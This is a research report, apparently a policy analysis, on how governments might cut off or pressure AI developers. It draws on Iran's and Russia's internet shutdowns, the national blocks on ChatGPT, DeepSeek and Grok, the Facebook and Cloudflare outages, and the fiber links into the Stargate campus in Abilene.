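Iran approved certain services for everyone, as it had with Google Search, and gave certain people access to nearly everything. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation Iran's Strategic Internet Shutdown* (2026) explains that privileged individuals had "white" SIM cards from their mobile operators, while larger institutions got access at particular physical locations. News channels close to the state and the Revolutionary Guards kept publishing as independent outlets went silent. In March a government spokesperson said access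 was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further".

Businesses could also apply. In a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants had to prove their identity in person, register fixed internet addresses and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. On 14 April the government formally introduced a wider scheme called Internet Pro, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), and state-backed mobile operators began selling it. IPinfo's *Measuring Iran Internet Collapse 2026* lists the eligible groups as holders of commercial cards, registered freelancers, academics and some industries. The networks that held up best in IPinfo's measurements belonged to much the same groups.

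The system of exemptions took time to build. Comparing the two shutdowns, Madory found almost no traffic in the first ten days of the January shutdown, because a broad set of exemptions did not yet exist. By April traffic was orders of magnitude larger, though still a small fraction of normal. Exempt users also shared their connections with others, and a drop in traffic on 15 March reportedly coincided with a crackdown on this sharing.

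Officially, the blackout was meant to deny information to the enemy and prevent cyberattacks. Javadi Yeganeh, a sociologist at Tehran University, objected that military officials and diplomats had full access although they were more likely targets. The shutdown also continued for almost seven weeks after the 8 April ceasefire. Security may have been one motive, but it does not explain who got access.

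### What the shutdowns cost

Estimates of Iran's losses from the shutdowns are usually between $35 million and $40 million a day. Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, acknowledged a loss of $35.7 million a day in January. Filterwatch gives 5 trillion tomans a day, which is the same amount at about 140,000 tomans to the dollar, so the two figures probably come from the same source. For the second shutdown, IODA cites an estimate of around $40 million a day by FactNameh, an Iranian fact-checking group. Over 86 days, that would be about $3.4 billion. Afshin Kolahi, an Iranian official, said in April that indirect losses raised the true figure to between $70 million and $80 million a day, which would roughly double the total.

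All of these numbers are uncertain. Bombing also closed businesses that spring, and nobody can fully separate its effects from those of the blackout. The daily loss probably changed too, as more companies got exemptions and others went bankrupt.

The losses fell mainly on people who had little say in the decision, while officials with white SIM cards could keep working. About 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy, according to the communications minister, and IODA reports that online retail collapsed even after Internet Pro began.

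### Russia's mobile shutdowns

Russia began cutting mobile internet systematically in May 2025, when it suspended service in more than 40 regions before the Victory Day celebrations. An independent monitoring project counted 655 shutdowns in June 2025 and 2,099 in July, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Rusia revine la telefoanele fixe, pe fondul restricțiilor de internet* (2026). Access Now has verified far fewer, so the totals depend heavily on how each tracker counts shutdowns and what evidence it requires.

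The Russian government says the cuts protect against Ukrainian drones, which it claims navigate by mobile signals. Skeptics point out that a drone can follow a preset route without a connection, and that shutdowns have hit regions far from the front. Both could be partly right. In *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026), a man in the Vologda region says restrictions now usually start almost immediately after a drone alert but do not always end with the all-clear.

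Between 15 September and 20 October 2026, the VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions. Most affected mobile service and lasted from a few hours to three days, while wired connections often stayed up. Amnezia, which has an interest in the subject because it sells a way around censorship, also described a new pattern in which shutdowns began at the same time in several regions, or on three operators at once in St. Petersburg. It took this as a sign that the state was trying to bring the providers under central control.

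In many places the mobile network still gives access to an approved list of sites. A traveler told Pedler that only these sites work in some smaller cities, while service is more or less normal in cities of over a million people. Sparing the big cities would reduce the political backlash, although Moscow also had outages in March, reportedly linked to tests of the lists. Local operators seem to have little choice. When the man in Vologda complained to the carrier MegaFon, its staff said they were following orders from higher authorities.

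Services on an approved list can also fail. After an attack on the data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, the traveler could not order groceries, call a taxi or use navigation, because the alternatives to Yandex were not on the list. A state that approves only one provider for each purpose makes the whole population dependent on that provider's equipment.

### Filters inside the carriers' networks

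Russia has no equivalent of TIC through which all foreign traffic must pass. Instead, Federal Law 90-FZ of 2019, often called the sovereign internet law, requires carriers to install filtering equipment, known as TSPU, in their own networks. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can use this equipment to inspect and block traffic. The law also lets the government separate Russia's network from the rest of the internet, and the authorities tested this for a whole day in Chechnya in December 2024.

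The filters have become more capable. According to Amnezia, they used to look for recognizable features of particular VPN protocols. Now they single out busy servers, examine the size, order and timing of packets, and automatically block a connection once enough suspicious signs accumulate.

But central equipment has not made blocking uniform. The synchronized shutdowns that Amnezia saw in October 2026 were new, even though the law had passed more than seven years earlier.

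### State companies and their landlines

The restrictions have also cost the Russian state money. State companies spent 118 million rubles on landline telephones from January to August 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to procurement data in the newspaper *Vedomosti* cited in Meduza's *Russian state companies more than triple spending on landline phones* (2026). Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landline phones* (2026) linked the purchases to mobile outages across nearly 80% of the country. An industry organization told *Vedomosti* that the restrictions had a major effect on demand.

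The sum is only about €1.26 million, which is tiny for the state companies of a country that size. The number of purchases rose by 12.5%, so most of the increase came from larger or more expensive orders. Suppliers also said that ministries and companies were replacing foreign telephone systems with Russian ones, and that customers wanted secure lines. Mikhail Oseyevsky, the head of Rostelecom, urged Russians to keep a landline at home like a fire extinguisher, but he has a commercial interest because Rostelecom sells landlines. The economy ministry still expects the number of landlines to fall from about 12 per 100 people to a little over 8 by 2029.

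The purchases are therefore modest evidence that state firms are preparing for outages, and better evidence that an organization can protect its own telephone calls cheaply. In March, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was asked how the outages in central Moscow were affecting the Kremlin, and he replied that the presidential administration used landlines. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) reports that ordinary Russians have had to resort to cash and paper maps. It also reports criticism from regional governors and pro-war reporters, who seldom criticize the state.

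### Do exemptions make a cutoff easier to keep up?

Madory argues that each exception to Iran's blackout relieved some of the pressure to end it. The comparison with Afghanistan supports this. The Taliban's ministers lost their own connections, and service returned within 48 hours, whereas many Iranian officials kept theirs and the second shutdown lasted almost three months. But Iran was also at war for part of that time and had a domestic network that Afghanistan lacked, so the exemptions may explain only some of the difference. Some pressure also remained despite the exemptions. Officials close to President Masoud Pezeshkian protested against tiered access in April, and he ordered service restored on 25 May.

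A country with hundreds of private carriers would struggle to copy the system nationally, because someone has to draw up the list of exemptions and enforce it wherever traffic crosses the border. Iran can do this mostly at one gateway, while Russia needed a law and years of installing equipment.

For a cutoff aimed at one AI developer, the list could be much shorter. Carriers could discard packets sent to the developer's published addresses unless they came from an exempt customer with its own registered address, such as a hospital or a ministry. This would not help a hospital that reaches the model through another company's software, because the carrier would see only that company's address. Exempting the customers the state cares about most would also weaken its leverage if they are among the developer's largest, because the developer would lose less and have less reason to comply.

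### Does it take a central gateway to cut quickly?

A single gateway does not seem to make a cutoff much faster. Iran's traffic took more than two hours to die away in January, while Egypt's carriers withdrew most of their routes within 20 minutes. A few private companies can evidently act fast if they all obey. Iranian providers went offline at different times in the 2019 shutdown, which suggests that a gateway mainly makes a cutoff more uniform. A gateway also gives private companies no chance to refuse, and lets the state restore service or grant an exception from one place.

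Where many private carriers own a country's connections to outside networks, the government would have to send an order to each of them. Any carrier that challenged the order in court, or that the government overlooked, would leave a path open. Foreign networks with equipment in the country would add more paths. A national cutoff there would therefore probably be slower and less complete than Iran's, unless the government had already installed its own filters.

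For a single campus, the number of carriers whose cables enter the site matters more than the number in the country. If there are three, orders to those three companies could control the campus's outside connections roughly as TIC controls Iran's. The orders would not affect copies of the model running elsewhere, which, like ArvanCloud's foreign servers, would be outside the area being cut off.

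## National blocks on single AI services: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator sent an order against ChatGPT to OpenAI, which blocked users in Italy itself, so no carrier had to. Italy and South Korea later took measures against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. These governments wanted a developer to change its product, so these cases are better evidence about leverage over an AI company than national internet shutdowns are.

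### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, opened an inquiry, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The article lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision that recounts the case, lists its objections that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training models on it, produced inaccurate statements about people and did not check users' ages.

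OpenAI could hardly obey the order and keep serving Italians, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the order took effect when OpenAI received it and that the company then blocked access from Italy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

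The two sides then moved quickly. OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its executives spoke with the regulator by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained on personal data;
- let people object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from others;
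- let people have false statements about them corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show users the notice before they registered;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- let users opt out of that training;
- add an age gate.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for verifying users' ages by 31 May.

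OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. In return, the regulator suspended its ban but continued the investigation, and Italians got ChatGPT back after about four weeks. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the new information was available outside Italy and even outside Europe.

The Garante also accepted slightly less than it had asked for. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements and meanwhile offered a form and an email address for requests. The Garante had wanted the age gate to exclude anyone who gave an age under 18, but OpenAI's gate admitted users aged 13 to 17 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed.

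The information campaign, due after service returned, went worse. OpenAI bought space in two newspapers without first agreeing on the content, and the Garante objected strongly. In June the Garante judged a broader plan below its expectations. It could have reimposed the ban, but that would have meant cutting Italians off from ChatGPT again because of a dispute over advertisements.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly over the campaign. Rome's civil court annulled the decision in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the Italian regulator should have transferred the case to its Irish counterpart before reaching a decision, because OpenAI had a recognized Irish subsidiary by then.

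### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek's web chatbot had been available in Italy since November 2023, and its app arrived on 15 January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the company about its data practices. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected the argument about the GDPR because people in Italy were using the service. The regulator found several violations, including an inadequate privacy notice, storage of data in China without the required safeguards and the lack of a representative in the EU. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. By the day of the order, the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked,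 and people who had already registered could log in.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not block Italian users from its website. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the violation. It could not order carriers to block the site, because Italian law let authorities order blocks over copyright or illegal betting but not over privacy. The association, whose members did not include the largest carriers, did not block the site.

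*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market", but this seems too strong if anyone in Italy with a browser could keep using it.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) also began by questioning DeepSeek, but here the company admitted, on 31 January 2025, that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched its service globally. The PIPC had found that DeepSeek was sending users' data, including the text of their prompts, to other companies without consent, among them TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

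The PIPC recommended a temporary suspension because it expected the corrections to take a long time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information"*. DeepSeek accepted, and its app left the Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February. The Korea Times (2025) called the suspension voluntary, and nobody had ordered it, but DeepSeek presumably knew that refusing the recommendation could lead to an order.

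South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek stopped only new downloads. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) noted that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the website stayed up. DeepSeek therefore kept much of its Korean audience while it negotiated. It was the country's second most popular chatbot, with about 1.2 million users in late January according to an estimate cited in The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns*.

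Over the following weeks DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative, let users exclude their prompts from training, published a privacy policy in Korean, added age checks and stopped sending prompts to ByteDance's cloud company. The PIPC published its findings on 24 April and told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already transferred. The app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after it left. DeepSeek accepted binding corrective measures and follow-up inspections at least twice a year in exchange for restored downloads.

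Christakis and Raj point out that the European version of the service still lacked the training opt-out in January 2026. A developer can evidently satisfy one country without changing its product elsewhere.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because of the images it produced. Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. Indonesia's communications ministry announced a temporary block on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their platforms. Malaysia's communications regulator followed on 11 January under the country's communications law. It had already sent X and xAI two notices that month, and considered their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful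 images.

Carriers implemented these blocks, which seem to have been easy to evade. Malaysian users could get past the DNS block with a VPN or a different resolver, and Grok was also built into X, which neither country had blocked. Surfshark, a VPN seller, has counted at least 16 restrictions on X worldwide since Grok's launch, each of which would also have cut off the chatbot inside X. Blocking only the chatbot is harder for a government, because encryption hides which requests are for Grok.

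X had limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, the day before Indonesia blocked Grok. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, once its regulator was satisfied with the new safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after about three weeks, in return for a letter describing X's measures against misuse, but kept the right to block Grok again.

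### What each kind of block misses

DNS blocking doesn't stop users who change resolvers, and blocking IP addresses can also take down unrelated sites. Carriers can avoid both problems by filtering connections based on server name.

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the site's name unencrypted so that the server knows which site the user wants. A carrier with equipment that can inspect each new connection can read this name and break the connection without affecting other sites at the same address. This fails if the browser also encrypts the name, which newer browsers can do with sites that support it. A VPN based abroad gets around all three methods, unless the carrier blocks the VPN too.

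Removing an app from a store leaves the website and existing installations working, and it requires the store's cooperation. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the notices were not binding, and both companies kept the app in their German stores. Christakis and Raj add that some Chinese phones appear to come with DeepSeek already installed, so their owners don't need a store to get it.

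The developer can block more thoroughly than any of these intermediaries because it controls the website, apps and accounts, and can check a customer's payment card or phone number. It can still miss someone who uses a VPN and an account registered abroad.

Network measurements do not detect this kind of block reliably. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026), which used tests from 74 countries over two weeks in April 2026, found ChatGPT completely blocked in one country and signs of interference in 12 more. In China every test of ChatGPT's site failed, while every test of Claude's succeeded. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a person there could load the page and still be refused an account. Russia's approved lists can cause the reverse problem by making a chatbot unreachable on a phone even though nobody has ordered a block on it.

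None of these methods blocks the same model inside another company's product. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, stayed available in Italy throughout the ChatGPT ban. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so any company with suitable hardware can run a copy. An order against DeepSeek's own service does not affect those copies.

### Did people stop using the services?

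The best measurement of a block's effects comes from Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. This suggests that people who depended on ChatGPT soon regained access or found a substitute. Programmers are better than most people at evading blocks, though, so the ban may have kept a larger share of the general public off ChatGPT.

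The evidence on DeepSeek covers whole regions. Its share of use stayed low in Europe and North America, which Christakis and Raj attribute partly to regulators. It is hard to say how much the privacy orders contributed, because people there also had plenty of good alternatives and many employers had banned DeepSeek on security grounds. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after it released R1. This shows that DeepSeek could grow quickly while Italy's ban was in force, but not whether the ban worked, because the figure counts model files downloaded worldwide rather than people using the chatbot.

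### Lost access, fines or publicity?

OpenAI probably made concessions in 2023 more because of lost access than because of the fine, which came 18 months after service returned and was later overturned in court. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI made its changes because a regulator had forced it to act. But OpenAI shut off access in Italy itself, and the threat of penalties may explain why. A company that ignores such an order risks a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. OpenAI also faced investigations that spring by regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany, and a quick settlement in Italy might have discouraged them from issuing bans.

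The publicity also put pressure on the regulator. A regulator that takes away a popular product has its own reasons to settle. The Associated Press reported that Matteo Salvini, a government minister, publicly welcomed ChatGPT's return.

DeepSeek's behavior in Italy is the best evidence that losing access may not be enough to make a developer comply. It withdrew from the Italian app stores within a day of the first questions, and a year later it had still not satisfied the Garante. But it did make concessions to AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, which was concerned about the chatbot's false answers. According to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), DeepSeek promised changes to its service for Italians and a progress report within 120 days. If it fell short, the authority could reopen the case and fine it up to €10 million.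 In May 2025 DeepSeek also appointed an EU representative within a week of a Greek order to do so, although Greece had not blocked it.

This looks like a response to legal pressure rather than to lost access, but the demands also took little effort to meet. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told The Star that changes to the interface and terms were relatively easy, while technical improvements were harder to guarantee.

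Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's cooperation in South Korea to the importance of that market and to the PIPC's enforcement record, which included ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They add that DeepSeek's slowness in Europe may have a simpler explanation, since it reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was facing a dozen regulators at once.

The causes are hardest to separate in Grok's case. xAI first restricted images before Indonesia or Malaysia blocked the service, and it introduced the broader restriction in the same week that Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. xAI probably had more to lose in Britain and California than in Indonesia and Malaysia. The blocks may have added to the pressure, but there is little reason to think they would have worked alone.

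In each of these cases, the company could comply by changing notices, settings or filters and keep selling the same model. None of the governments asked a developer to withdraw its best model or stop training a new one. A company might rather lose a market the size of Italy permanently than accept such a demand.

### Blocking a market and acting at the source

A foreign developer loses only one country's customers to a national block, so the strength of the threat depends roughly on that country's share of the developer's business and the chance that other countries will follow. The European Union can threaten a much larger loss than Italy can. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported that month. A developer could still refuse to comply and sell elsewhere.

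A developer has no such option against the state where it is based. That state has authority over the company and often over the buildings where its models run, so it can stop a model for customers in every country, as the United States showed with its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

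## Facebook 2021 and Cloudflare 2025: large services disconnected by accident

The governments that acted against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok left the developers' data centers connected. The best evidence of what happens when a large company's data centers lose their own network comes from 4 October 2021, when Facebook accidentally disconnected all of its data centers for about six hours while their power stayed on. A failure at Cloudflare in November 2025 had a narrower effect, keeping many people off the ChatGPT and Claude websites for about three hours although the models were apparently working.

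### How Facebook lost its network

Facebook's services ran over a private network, or backbone, with tens of thousands of miles of optical fiber. In an engineering post the day after the outage, Facebook (2021) said that its large data centers stored data and did the heavy computing, while smaller facilities connected the backbone to the rest of the internet. A request from a phone went to the nearest small facility and then across the backbone to a large data center. An AI service that has relays near its users but runs its models elsewhere has much the same structure.

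During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to check the available capacity of Facebook's backbone, but the command took down every connection in it. Facebook had software to audit such commands and stop mistakes, but a bug let this one through. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add to its post, so that post is the main evidence about the original mistake.

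A second failure followed within minutes. The small facilities also housed Facebook's DNS servers, and each facility automatically withdrew the route announcements for those servers if it lost contact with the data centers. This rule is sensible when one facility has a fault, because lookups then go to a healthy one. But every facility had lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their routes, and nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

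Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, described the outage as seen from Cloudflare, which runs a large public DNS resolver. They saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and by about 15:50 lookups of facebook.com were failing. Some other Facebook addresses still had routes but were of little use without DNS.

The BGP withdrawals were an automatic response to the loss of Facebook's backbone, but the view from outside suggested a different cause. On the day of the outage, Madory told Krebs on Security (2021) that someone at Facebook had caused an update to the company's BGP records, which was a reasonable reading of the data. Repairing DNS alone would not have restored the service, because the small facilities still could not fetch anything from the data centers.

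Facebook went offline at least as fast as Egypt's carriers had in 2011, probably because a single command could reach its whole backbone.

### What stayed on, and what staff could no longer do

The machines in the data centers still had electricity. Facebook did not publish what they kept running, but power use at individual data centers fell by tens of megawatts, as one would expect if the servers were on but had far fewer requests to answer. A job that needed only machines and data in one building could presumably have continued, though nobody outside could have used the result.

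The engineers had lost their normal remote access to the data centers because it ran over the same network. Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate connection for managing equipment when the main one fails, was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to find the fault.

Other staff also lost email and internal messaging, and their digital badges stopped opening office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). A source at the company told NBC that people were "just sort of standing around" and could not get into tools from other suppliers, according to CircleID (2021). They may have lost access to those tools because they could not use the company's security login, a problem that Data Center Dynamics said made recovery harder.

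Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centers. The buildings were hard to enter, and the company had made the routers inside hard to alter even for someone standing next to them, so it took extra time to get people in and authorized to work. Facebook concluded that better daily protection against intruders was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. An AI developer that wants to protect its model weights from theft would have reason to make the same choice. If its engineers rely on its own models to diagnose faults, an outage might also leave them without those models, a problem Facebook did not have.

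Routing activity resumed at about 21:00 UTC, and facebook.com resolved again at 21:20. The engineers then restored services in stages, because a sudden surge of traffic could have caused new crashes and the jump in power use could have endangered the electrical systems. They had practiced for this in the company's "storm drills", which take a service, a data center or a whole region offline, but they had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone. The services returned without another widespread failure.

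The swing in power could be much larger at an AI campus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at that data center in Memphis, Tennessee, can draw 340 megawatts. If most of that equipment were serving customers when the network failed, the operators might need to be as careful about restarting as Facebook was.

### What six hours cost

ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021) put Facebook's lost revenue at $60 million to $100 million and the temporary fall in its market value at $47 billion. The revenue estimate is more useful because there were other reasons for its shares to fall that day, including a television interview the night before in which a former employee, Frances Haugen, accused the company of putting profit ahead of safety.

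Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the mistake. Many businesses that sold through Facebook's services lost almost a day of work and revenue, according to CPS-VO's *Facebook outage caused by own engineers* (2021). People also could not use their Facebook accounts to log in to other companies' sites.

The outage increased the load on networks unrelated to Facebook. Martinho and Strickx found that DNS resolvers handled 30 times as many queries as usual because apps kept retrying and people kept reloading pages. Lookups for Twitter, Signal and other messaging services also rose. Customers of a chatbot could turn to a rival just as quickly, though a six-hour outage is too short to show how many would stay there.

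### How Cloudflare's failure reached ChatGPT and Claude

On 18 November 2025, a fault occurred at Cloudflare, a company whose network stands between users and many websites. The network serves about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). It delivers pages and checks whether each visitor is a person or a program.

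Cloudflare's incident report (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change caused a query that listed the signals used to detect bots to return duplicates. The resulting file doubled in size, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine in the network. The software that handles traffic normally used about 60 signals and had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

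The crashes were hard to diagnose. Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes, and it came out bad only when the query ran on a part of the database that engineers had already updated, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down by coincidence. Engineers suspected an attack at first, and they did not stop the bad files from spreading until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and everything was working by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

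ThousandEyes (2025) found that users' packets reached Cloudflare, which then failed to process the requests and returned server errors, so this was not a network cutoff in the ordinary sense. Customers on Cloudflare's newer software got errors, while the older version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked likely bots could turn real people away.

OpenAI (2025) reported a partial failure, although some news coverage described ChatGPT as completely down. Many visitors to ChatGPT's website, Sora's website and the company's developer site saw errors between about 11:30 and 14:40 UTC. The phone apps and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models, kept working. Windows Central's *ChatGPT was completely down* reported that some people on the website saw a request to unblock a Cloudflare address. OpenAI said afterwards that it would make its authentication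 system more resilient, which suggests that the weak point was the check on visitors rather than the path to the model.

Anthropic's notices are consistent with a similar failure. The copy in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) lists only claude.ai as affected, from 12:03 to 15:20 UTC. Anthropic announced a fix at 12:20, but almost two hours later it attributed the problem to an outside vendor. Even skilled engineers may need hours to discover that a fault is in another company's network.

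Cloudflare's customers also had trouble working around the outage because, as at Facebook, the tools for doing so depended partly on the systems that had failed. To change their settings, customers had to log in to a control panel, and its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for bots. Turnstile had stopped loading, so most people who were not already logged in could not get in. Companies that used another Cloudflare product, Access, to admit staff to internal software had widespread login failures until 13:05.

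An order to Cloudflare to drop OpenAI as a customer might have had roughly the same immediate effect as the accident. The websites would have failed, while the apps and service to most business customers continued. But OpenAI could have moved its websites to another content delivery company or accepted connections directly. The accident is poor evidence of how long that would take, because OpenAI recovered once Cloudflare corrected its mistake.

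### Rival developers on the same infrastructure

Later accidents exposed other shared suppliers. In July 2026 the provider behind OpenAI's regional disruption made a mistake similar to Facebook's. Its maintenance system performed routine work on more devices than intended and removed routes that connected its regions. OpenAI began moving traffic elsewhere after about an hour, well before the provider had restored the region. Facebook could not move its traffic because its mistake had disconnected all of its data centers at once.

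On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, blamed its computing center in Memphis and apologized to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic was probably one of them. According to Epoch AI, it had agreed in May to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, and it blamed its own errors that morning on an infrastructure problem.

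The link remains unconfirmed, though, and OpenAI's outage may have been separate. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a routing error that began at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and had fixed it in about half an hour. ITPro relayed speculation that people had rushed to ChatGPT when Grok and Claude failed, which could have added to the load but would not explain a routing error.

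If Anthropic did lose capacity in Memphis, a government that cut off the site to punish SpaceXAI would also have hurt a competitor. It might have hurt Anthropic more than SpaceXAI, depending on whose models were running there. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it would probably have kept some of its service.

### How a deliberate cutoff would differ

These accidents came without warning, whereas a government that wants a concession has to communicate its threat first. With a week's notice, a developer could give engineers emergency access that does not depend on the company's own login system, move its most valuable customers to other data centers, and station staff at the sites it expected to be cut off. The first hours of a threatened cutoff might therefore be less chaotic than those of Facebook's outage.

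The later days would probably be worse. Facebook's engineers could end the outage as soon as they reached the right machines, and Cloudflare wanted to restore service as much as its customers did. If carriers disconnected a site under a government order, the developer would have no service even if all its routers worked. Its engineers would have to find a connection that the order did not cover, while its lawyers tried to get the order lifted.

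Multiplying the cost of a short outage gives only a rough estimate of the cost of a long one. At the rate ThousandEyes estimated, Facebook would have lost between $240 million and $400 million a day, or roughly $7 billion to $12 billion in a month. Some advertisers presumably spent their money later in the week, which they could not have done if Facebook had been offline for a month. An AI developer's daily losses might also rise as an outage continued. Subscribers who have already paid for the month cost the company little if they lose access for an afternoon, but they might cancel after two weeks, and a business that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model may never return.

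Facebook's managers also did not have to decide whether to meet a demand, because no one was asking them to change a product or hand over a model to get the network back. Even a perfect estimate of the damage from an outage would therefore not show whether a developer would give in to a government.

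## One AI campus: what cutting its fiber would stop

Facebook lost all of its data centers at once, but a government pressing an AI developer might start with one large site. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because it is already running and several companies involved have published details. Stargate is a data-center program of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Abilene third among the sites it tracks. The campus's computing equipment can draw about 824 megawatts, slightly more than San Diego uses on average.

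Several companies share control of the site. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), a local economic agency, says that Lancium owns the property and Crusoe, a developer, leases part of it. Crusoe constructs the buildings, and Oracle supplies the machines that OpenAI uses. According to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*, construction began in June 2024, and about a year later two of the eight planned buildings were in use for both training and inference.

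### Which cables reach Abilene

Public records on the campus's fiber are limited. The best-documented supplier is FiberLight, a Texas network company. FiberLight (2025) described itself as the first fiber provider for the Stargate Project, and its *Abilene, TX* page mentions Stargate alongside dark fiber in private conduit. The word "first" suggests other suppliers followed, but FiberLight did not name any.

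In February 2026 FiberLight (2026) announced 1,400 miles of new routes across West Texas, including a "third diverse route" into Abilene, so it presumably had two already. Diverse routes follow different paths so that one digging accident cannot cut them all. The company expected to finish parts of the project within six months and all of it in just under two years. It did not publish the exact paths, and a cable that reaches the city may not reach the campus.

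Other companies are building fiber nearby. Zayo's *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2026) describes a 649-mile underground route from Dallas to El Paso, with federal money covering about $55 million of the $92 million budget. The network build was 15% complete in September 2025, and Zayo planned to finish by the end of 2026. The route's stated purpose is rural broadband, and the project description doesn't tie it to Stargate. Uniti Wholesale's *Infrastructure Expansion Backed by the Largest Customer Contract in Uniti’s History* (2026) announced fiber from Dallas to AI sites in Amarillo and in Haskell, a town north of Abilene, for an unnamed large cloud company. Either network could give Abilene another fiber route if someone built a connecting cable.

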